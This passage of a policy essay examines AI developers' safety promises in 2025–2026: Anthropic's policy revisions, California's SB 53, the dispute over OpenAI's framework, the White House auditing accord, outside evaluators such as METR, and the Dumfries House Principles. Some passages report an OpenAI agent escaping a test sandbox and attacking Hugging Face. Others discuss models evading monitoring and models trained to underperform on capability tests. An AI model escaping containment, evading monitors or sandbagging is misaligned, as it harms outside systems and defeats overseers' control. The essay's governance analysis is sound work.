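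The first reason is grounds for better tests, but not for ending the promise. Anthropic was already handling ambiguous results by applying the safeguards whenever it could not rule out the danger. It therefore has to justify most of the change with the argument about competitors. That argument may be correct, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors and nobody knew whether governments would act. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

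In its favour, Anthropic changed the promise openly and before it came due. It rejected the option of defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, because this would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now regarded all such commitments by AI companies as worthless.

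In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine developers. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. Anthropic still ranked first, with a C+. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

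### When a promise should change

Some of the early promises deserved to be dropped. In 2023 Anthropic said its tests would leave enough of a safety margin to detect a dangerous capability before a model with six times as much effective computing power had it. A year later it admitted that no existing method could measure such a margin with confidence. The promise therefore protected no one, and keeping it would have forced Anthropic either to stop for no good reason or to pretend it was complying.

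Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of these revisions, including a 2024 review of its own compliance. The review found that the company had finished one set of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other tests. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. The reason is sensible, but the company relaxed a rule it had broken, and nobody outside the company had a say in the change.

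The timing of another change is more awkward. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who decides to steal a model. It put the standard into effect for the first time later that month. Anthropic argued that the biological threat it had in mind came from large numbers of people tricking the model into helping, and that few employees could steal the model. That could well be right. But a company that has just found a requirement difficult has a motive to conclude that it was unnecessary, and readers of a changelog can't tell whether the company reached that conclusion before or after it ran into difficulty.

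A company could make changes to its safety policy easier to trust by publishing the evidence for them well before the old rule applies, and by asking people who gain nothing from the changes to review them. Anthropic's board approves changes to its safety policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may have no time to object.

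Promises that later changed still had some effect. Anthropic says its policy led it to build the classifiers that now block dangerous biological requests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Lawmakers then drew on the idea of company safety frameworks.

### How the law binds a company to its own words

In the United States, the oldest legal remedy for a broken public promise is the law against deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. A company that advertises safety tests it does not run could therefore face a case even without a law specific to AI. The legal risk is much lower for a company that makes no promises.

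California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. It also prohibits them from making misleading statements about whether they are following it. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties directly, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them.

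| Law | Who is covered | Main duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deception law | Most businesses | Do not mislead customers | Federal Trade Commission; state attorneys general under state laws | Federal: about $53,000 per violation, mainly for breaking an earlier order; state amounts vary | In force |
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the framework duty applies above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report serious incidents | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
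| RAISE Act | Much the same large developers, after amendment | Publish and follow a framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce severe risks; signatories of the code do this through a framework | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 |

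The EU code is voluntary, so a company can refuse to sign it, as Meta did, and comply with the Act in some other way. If a company signs, the Commission judges its compliance mainly by whether it follows the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed all of it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The American penalties are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026) gives the text of SB 53's penalty section, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation and lets only the attorney general sue. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. That is about $128,000 a minute, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than eight minutes of revenue. At the same rate, 3% of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion. A $1 million fine makes *L* in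 the condition *p* × *L* > *C* too small to deter a company from releasing a valuable model a week early.

SB 53 can still raise *L* in other ways. A state lawsuit brings bad publicity and may force a company to hand over internal documents, and several violations could mean several fines. Penalties under ordinary deception law may also be larger than those under SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted 10,000 misled customers as separate violations, the total could reach $25 million.

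States have begun to use deception law against OpenAI. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that OpenAI had used deceptive practices to launch ChatGPT and disregarded safety warnings, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, mentions reports that autumn of a Federal Trade Commission investigation into OpenAI and other developers.

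### The allegation that OpenAI broke its framework

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) says this was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

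The Midas Project then claimed that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. Misalignment here means a model acting against its developer's wishes, for instance by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this one did not. It accepted that its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nolan (2026) reported the dispute for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

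Three passages in the framework matter.

| Passage | What it says | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity | Requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" | The Midas Project, because it doesn't mention autonomy |
| The risk beside those safeguards | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could get round OpenAI's controls could undermine its handling of every other risk | OpenAI, because this seems to explain why the safeguards are there |
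| The entry on long-range autonomy | A model that is High in any tracked category needs a "misalignment" safeguards report | Unclear: read literally, it covers every High model, but it appears as a response to autonomy |

The Midas Project's reading of the first passage is stronger than OpenAI's. OpenAI put its condition in the column that describes risks, not in the column that lists what the company must do, which is where a reader would look for requirements. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said he read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. But OpenAI's reading has some basis, since people often interpret a safeguard in light of the danger it is meant to prevent. The entry on autonomy also counts against the literal reading. OpenAI had already treated other recent models as High in biology, so on that reading all of them needed a misalignment report too.

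The first passage applies only to large-scale use inside OpenAI, which is narrower than people suggested in the public argument. A breach would therefore depend on how widely the company's own staff and systems used the model, and outsiders could not see that.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which the framework defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A model can count as High in cybersecurity if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, which would seem to require that autonomy almost by definition. It can also count as High if it automates the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, which might require less independence. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and relied on substitute tests and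 the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of completing tasks alone.

This dispute raises both doubts about principles, because two readers interpreted the same words differently and the company held the evidence that would decide between them. SB 53 could in theory address both, since a court can interpret the text and order OpenAI to produce its records. The law exempts statements about compliance that a company made reasonably and in good faith. This exception could protect OpenAI's claim to have complied, but it does not cover the separate duty to follow the framework.

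Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could bring such a case. In February his office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. He sued OpenAI in mid-November 2026, but over a different matter. In July an OpenAI agent had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026) and those of other states wrote to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that the environment was isolated. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) announced a demand for information at the end of September.

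Bonta's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the lawsuit accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. No court has yet decided these allegations. The passage that OpenAI called ambiguous was a warning about models that could get round "sandboxing or monitoring services", and five months later, in the July incident, an OpenAI agent escaped from a sandbox. That incident involved later models, so it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous.

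### Whether legal duties encourage vaguer promises

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework gives the company a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53 as requiring companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it, and change it when necessary. If OpenAI had added the words about autonomy to its list of safeguards before the release, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker case, even though the model and its dangers would have been the same.

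Companies have also separated their legal promises from their voluntary ones. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for its duties under Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic likewise has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Having two documents lets a company keep its more ambitious promises in the one that is harder to enforce.

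Developers have an innocent reason to keep their voluntary framework separate from the one the law requires. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. A single document could easily be too narrow for the law or too broad for the company's purpose. A misleading statement about the voluntary document could still be illegal, since SB 53 forbids false claims about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

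The timing doesn't show that the law made Anthropic vaguer. In October 2024, eleven months before Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic replaced some specific test methods with general requirements because the science was changing quickly. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund call the 2026 version of the policy the most significant update so far. It came less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but Anthropic's stated reasons concerned competitors, politics and the limits of testing. Legal advice may have contributed, but outsiders would be unlikely to know.

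Legislators can limit the problem by specifying what a framework must contain. SB 53 does this to some extent by requiring developers to describe their thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU code is far more detailed. More detailed rules are harder to evade but may soon be out of date, like Anthropic's margin of safety. They also require legislators to choose the acceptable level of risk, which SB 53 mostly leaves to the companies.

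### A hiring law that few people checked

New York City avoided vague promises by setting precise requirements. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must tell candidates that it uses the tool and post a summary of the audit results, which compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. The law sets no passing mark for the audit, so an employer can comply while using a badly biased tool.

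In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues published a test of compliance in which student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law and how many had no tool it covered. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool does so.

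The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints, and received two in the first two years. Rejected candidates have little chance to complain because they rarely know that software made the decision, especially if the employer has failed to post the notice. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's public auditor, published a review of the department's work. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. They also found that the city's telephone helpline had misdirected most of their test calls about the law.

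SB 53 gives its enforcer better sources of information. Developers must report serious incidents to the state, and large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for employees who believe in good faith that the company is creating a catastrophic danger or has broken the law. Employees who successfully sue over retaliation can recover their legal costs. An engineer at OpenAI would know how widely the company had used GPT-5.3-Codex internally, while the Midas Project could only read the published documents.

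## The 2026 White House accord and the outside evaluators

In September 2026, six AI companies promised President Trump that they would hire outside auditors. These auditors could in principle see much more than the Midas Project, which had to rely on published documents. Nobody can fine a company for breaking this promise, and each company picks its own auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given a few independent evaluators access to their internal work. One of them, METR, has published its assessment of Anthropic's claim that its models pose little risk.

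### Four promises on one page

Trump and the companies' leaders signed the accord at the White House on 29 September. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) lists the signers as Elon Musk, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google's Sundar Pichai. Early reports named Musk's company as xAI or X, but the White House later listed SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

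The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes the four commitments. Each company will run controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, so that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will make sure the controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator will independently assess whether they do. An independent committee of the board of directors will oversee the arrangement and receive reports from the auditors and the teams that run the controls.

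The internal team and the outside auditor both have to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company designs its monitoring to review one in every hundred sessions in which an AI agent works by itself, and the software does so, an auditor can truthfully report that the control operates as intended, though nobody reviews the other 99. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, similarly complained to the BBC that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety".

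The accord sets no penalty for a breach. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to police themselves", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*. Existing law still applies in limited cases. For example, a company that announced an auditor it had not hired could face a deception case.

People at the signing also disagreed about what the accord was for. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), published by Axios, reports that Amodei stressed it was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the job as done. The text mentions future "laws or regulations" vaguely enough to suit both men. They can agree to hire auditors even if one sees this as a step towards legislation and the other as a reason not to legislate. Sunstein would call this an incompletely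 theorized agreement, and it may hold until Congress votes on a bill.

### The December deadlines

In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force met the six companies, and on 3 December the White House published dates for the promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

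| Deadline | Promise | What an outsider could check | What nobody could check without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company announces a team | Whether the team has enough staff and authority |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if either side discloses it | The scope of the work, the fee, and any limits on publication |
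| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap, and later whether its dates slip | Whether the controls work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Nothing, unless the company publishes them | What the standards require and whether staff follow them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a first compliance review by a committee of independent directors | Perhaps the names of the members | Whether they met, what they saw and what they decided |

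These dates are a clear improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had none. But the roadmap is the only item the companies promised to make public. A company could meet the deadlines for a safety team and an auditor with existing staff and evaluators it already works with, so finding in January that every deadline had been met would not show that the accord had changed anything. The companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting, so a company that tried to arrange one and failed would still have kept its promise.

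The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They are also due a month before the standards, so an auditor who starts on 1 January may have no standards to audit against until February, and will then use ones that the company wrote.

The White House has announced no sanction for missing a date, but the government could still make trouble for a company that does. One of the force's vice chairs is Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the Defense Department's talks with Anthropic. The administration tried to cut Anthropic off from federal business over two contract terms, so other companies have reason to fear similar treatment. This kind of pressure is unreliable as enforcement, however, because it depends on what officials want at the time. They might overlook a late audit or punish a trivial lapse according to whether they like the company.

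### A testing framework that the public cannot read

The accord was the administration's second voluntary scheme of the year. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, which Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) summarises. The order gave officials until 1 August to design a framework under which developers could let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days. The examination would take place before the developer released the model to "trusted partners" chosen jointly with the government, and so possibly well before public release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

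The framework applies to "covered frontier models", which the order does not define. Officials from the National Security Agency and elsewhere were to set the threshold through a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer may therefore have to ask the government whether its model is covered.

The administration kept the framework itself confidential. In ARI (2026), a letter to Trump dated 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations asked him to release it. They accepted that the government might need to withhold parts for national security, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. They argued that early access gives officials power to restrict what the public may use, that sharing the framework only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress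 needs to read it before writing laws on the same subject. The administration appears not to have published the framework by early December.

The signatories included Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for less regulation, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The two groups would probably disagree about what the framework should require, but both want to be able to read it.

Keeping the test secret is easy to defend, because developers who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and avoid the threshold. It is much harder to defend keeping secret what the companies and the government have promised each other. Outsiders cannot see whether the companies are keeping the September accord, but they can at least read it. They do not know what would count as a breach of the June framework.

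### What an audit needs

Suppose a company tells its board that its monitoring catches dangerous behaviour by AI agents. To test this claim, an auditor needs a standard that defines dangerous behaviour and sets how much of it the monitoring must catch. The auditor also needs access to the company's logs, and permission to run separate tests because the logs contain only what the company chose to record.

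Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, warns that oversight "begins too late" without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. For example, an auditor hired in December can't establish what managers knew in September unless somebody wrote it down at the time.

An auditor's independence depends largely on who chooses and pays them. Some of the best evidence comes from pollution control, where Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For about half the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from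 a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing how the auditors were paid. The repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal, and AI safety can't be measured as simply as pollution. But the accord leaves AI companies to choose their own auditors, and presumably to pay them, much as the Gujarat plants did before the experiment.

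A separate fund can reduce an auditor's dependence without removing it. Meta pays for the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about posts, through a trust, so the company can't immediately cut off the board's money after a ruling it dislikes. But Meta decides whether to top up the trust. Two days after the accord, the board argued in an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), that AI needed independent oversight too.

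An auditor who is not allowed to publish can inform only the company, which may already know about the problem. Publishing a finding lets customers, journalists and prosecutors act on it. But a detailed account of weak security can also help an attacker, and staff may speak less freely to an auditor who might quote them.

Finally, somebody has to act on what the auditor finds. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The staff who gave those warnings already had access, so more monitoring would not have helped much if executives ignored the results. A board committee that hears directly from safety staff and auditors might have helped. Unfortunately, the committee's first meeting is the only item on the December list that the companies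 merely aim for.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to resident bank examiners, whom American regulators station inside the largest banks. In mid-November OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

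| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Resident bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Anthropic | OpenAI | The regulator |
| What they can see | Much of what an employee can | What falls within an agreed scope | What the regulator demands, with the law behind it |
| Who controls publication | METR; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | The assessors; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | The regulator, which normally keeps findings confidential |
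| Who can order changes | Anthropic | OpenAI | The regulator |

Anthropic's comparison of outside evaluators with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' power to enforce. A bank can't dismiss its examiner, and a regulator that finds a serious problem can fine the bank or order it to change. But the comparison also understates how much the public can learn from METR, which can publish what it finds, while a bank's customers rarely learn what the examiners wrote.

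METR has broader access at Anthropic than the assessors appear to have at OpenAI, where each organisation works within an agreed scope. An agreed scope is reasonable when a small team has only a few months, but it lets the company keep evaluators away from an area it knows is weak. But OpenAI's arrangement involves four organisations, so one may notice what another missed. Anthropic also works with other evaluators, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish than it gives METR.

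Redaction matters most when a company can use it to remove bad news. "Confidential information" could cover almost anything inside a company, so Anthropic's narrow redactions sound safer than OpenAI's, though readers can't be sure without knowing what each company removed. An evaluator can partly solve this by stating whether the redactions changed the report's conclusions. Delay is a subtler problem because companies replace their best models within months, and a report published three months late may describe a model that few people still use.

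METR has in the past declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations and relied on donations, though it has accepted free access to models. This protects its independence better than charging a fee would. But METR still needs the companies' permission to do its most valuable work, and they could withdraw it after a harsh report. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so Goodfire may feel freer than most evaluators to criticise OpenAI, but OpenAI's managers could reasonably question its motives.

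A company would find it awkward to end these arrangements. If Anthropic sent METR's six staff away after an unfavourable report, journalists would ask why. Public attention therefore gives the evaluators some protection, though no law protects them.

Letting outside researchers in has already led to changes at OpenAI. Before the company announced its four assessors, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent three weeks testing how it monitors the AI agents it uses internally. METR reported in October that they had found gaps. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all runs of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. Nobody forced OpenAI to do this. It wanted to know what the researchers would find, which may not be true of every company that hires an auditor to meet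 a deadline.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, published on 20 October, is the best recent example of an outside organisation testing an AI company's claims about its own safety. METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm.

METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This makes the conclusion less reassuring than it sounds, because it has to be re-examined each time the company builds a more capable model, whereas trust in safeguards might carry over.

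METR also had low confidence in the evidence. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

An invented example shows why the second admission matters. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% suspicion that the risk is high, then runs a test that never raises a false alarm. If the test would catch a high risk nine times in ten and finds nothing, the suspicion falls to

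(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1%.

If the test would catch it only three times in ten, a clean result leaves the suspicion at

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7%.

Both reviewers could write "we found no evidence of high risk", but the second reviewer has learned very little. METR deserves credit for stating clearly how little its methods might detect.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since details of weak monitoring are sensitive. But a careful reader of the public version would have come away too optimistic about the monitoring, and could have learned this only from someone who had seen the withheld examples.

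The review only partly counts as verification, because Anthropic wrote the risk report and produced most of the evidence behind it. METR's staff now have employee-like access and may be able to gather more evidence themselves. But METR did ask whether the evidence was good enough as well as whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, and an audit of controls "operating as intended" might cover only the procedures.

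METR's criticism led to no penalty or deadline. Anthropic can choose whether to improve its next report, and investors, customers and legislators can decide how much the criticism matters to them.

### The case for self-regulation

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation standard, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. He was writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers voluntary arrangements to regulation.

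Speed is the strongest argument on this side. The companies signed in September and promised to have auditors by the end of December. Congress has been much slower. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House AI task force report, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A law that requires a particular test could go out of date in the same way.

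Supporters also point to the companies' expertise. Trump said that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into models because they were so complex. The people who understand a frontier model best usually work for the company that built it, and they may notice a danger before anyone else knows the model exists. Companies sometimes act on such knowledge without a legal duty to do so. The day before the accord, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns, according to a BBC report that MercoPress cites.

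The argument from speed applies better to the promises than to the audits, which have no completion date. The argument from expertise supports giving experts access, but it doesn't justify letting the company choose them. The two outside researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring found gaps that its own specialists had left open. The OpenAI staff whose warnings executives reportedly ignored also had plenty of expertise.

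Competition between auditors could make voluntary audits worse. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules for auditors would protect those "who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't". A careful audit takes longer, costs more and is more likely to find something embarrassing. If any firm can call itself an AI auditor, a company that wants only to meet the December deadline can hire the cheapest or most lenient one.

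Some critics would rely on the courts instead. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing AI's risks required "robust legal liability", along with regulation and an end to the race between developers. Liability gives a company a reason to find its own faults without a court having to specify in advance how to look for them. But a lawsuit usually comes after somebody has been hurt, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Audits and liability work well together, since a company that had ignored an auditor's warning would find it much harder to defend itself in court.

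### Licensing the auditors

Two members of the House drafted a system of compulsory audits months before the accord. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, proposes that a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license "independent verification organizations". The Center would set their qualifications, standards of practice and conflict-of-interest rules, and could suspend or revoke their licences. It would also review their audits and could refer a company to the Attorney General.

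| | September 2026 accord | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | Anyone the company hires | Licensed organisations |
| What they judge | Whether controls operate "as intended" | Compliance with the law, and whether the company's safeguards are adequate |
| Who receives the results | A committee of the company's board | The Center |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation, counted again each day it continues |

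The draft's penalty of $1 million a day accumulates, so a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation and does not expressly count violations by the day. But $1 million a day is only about 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, which would probably worry a developer more than the fine.

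Auditors would have to decide whether a company had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The draft defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, which is 100 deaths on average, and will probably save 1,000 lives through better medicine. The model passes on a simple count of lives. Many people would still refuse to let a company take that chance with strangers' lives, and two competent auditors could disagree about it without either making a mistake. A licence can establish that both auditors are qualified, but it can't resolve their disagreement.

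The draft has other weaknesses. The Center would publish redacted summaries of findings across all the audits, so readers might not learn which company had done badly. The public learns more from METR's reports on named companies. Another clause would bar governments from regulating an activity by using information about it that developers or evaluators had shared with the Center. A company's lawyers could try to use that clause to block action based on an audit, though the Center's explicit power to refer cases to the Attorney General suggests the drafters did not intend this. The section that creates the Center would expire three years after enactment, when the system might have only just started to work well.

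Licensing doesn't guarantee independence either. Arthur Andersen was a licensed accounting firm when it approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and it earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors and by making a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring them. The six AI companies could copy the second reform without waiting for a law, by letting the board committees in the accord choose and pay the auditors.

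Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence and would override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording about state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Not requiring a licence has some merit, because very few organisations can now evaluate a frontier model and a slow licensing process could keep some of them out. But without licensing, careful auditors could lose work to cheaper rivals.

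Anthropic's bill would let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. METR had close to the best evidence available to any outsider when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, and it could neither confidently rule out misalignment nor show that the risk was high. On similar evidence, a court applying the bill would almost certainly allow a release that a regulator requiring proof of safety would have to stop.

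## The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the day after the White House published deadlines for the companies in its accord, the Ditchley Foundation published ten AI principles that carry no penalties. Ditchley is a British charity that brings together leaders from the United States and Europe to discuss international problems. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped develop the principles in confidential talks. During the same months, leaders of several of these companies publicly disagreed about how fast to develop AI and how much to let it decide.

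### From Dumfries House to Buckingham Palace

King Charles III met AI leaders on 17 September at Dumfries House in Ayrshire, Scotland. According to ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026), his guests included Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and OpenAI chief financial officer Sarah Friar. The palace also expected someone from Anthropic. The King told his guests he found the development of AI both intriguing and "deeply concerning", and asked them to consider the "fundamental principles" that should guide it.

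The Ditchley Foundation ran the talks that followed. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) presents the principles as values and limits against which people can judge their choices. The foundation did not aim "to prescribe a regulatory system", and it accepted that the principles cannot resolve every philosophical question, such as AI's "ultimate form", or what it would mean for people's sense of self if they were no longer the only source of advanced intelligence.

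The King acknowledged robust debate and some disagreement during the drafting, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). Rival companies probably speak more freely in private, and may concede more. But outsiders don't know what the participants disagreed about, and those disagreements would be the best guide to what the wording leaves open. Ditchley could publish a list of the unresolved points without saying who took which side.

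### The ten principles

In short form, the principles are:

1. AI is essential to human progress.
2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Power brings responsibility and should be accountable.
5. Humans must remain accountable "where stakes are ultimate".
6. The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
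8. People should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly.
9. AI can and should create more fulfilling work that supports human dignity.
10. AI can and should widen the benefits of education for young and disadvantaged people.

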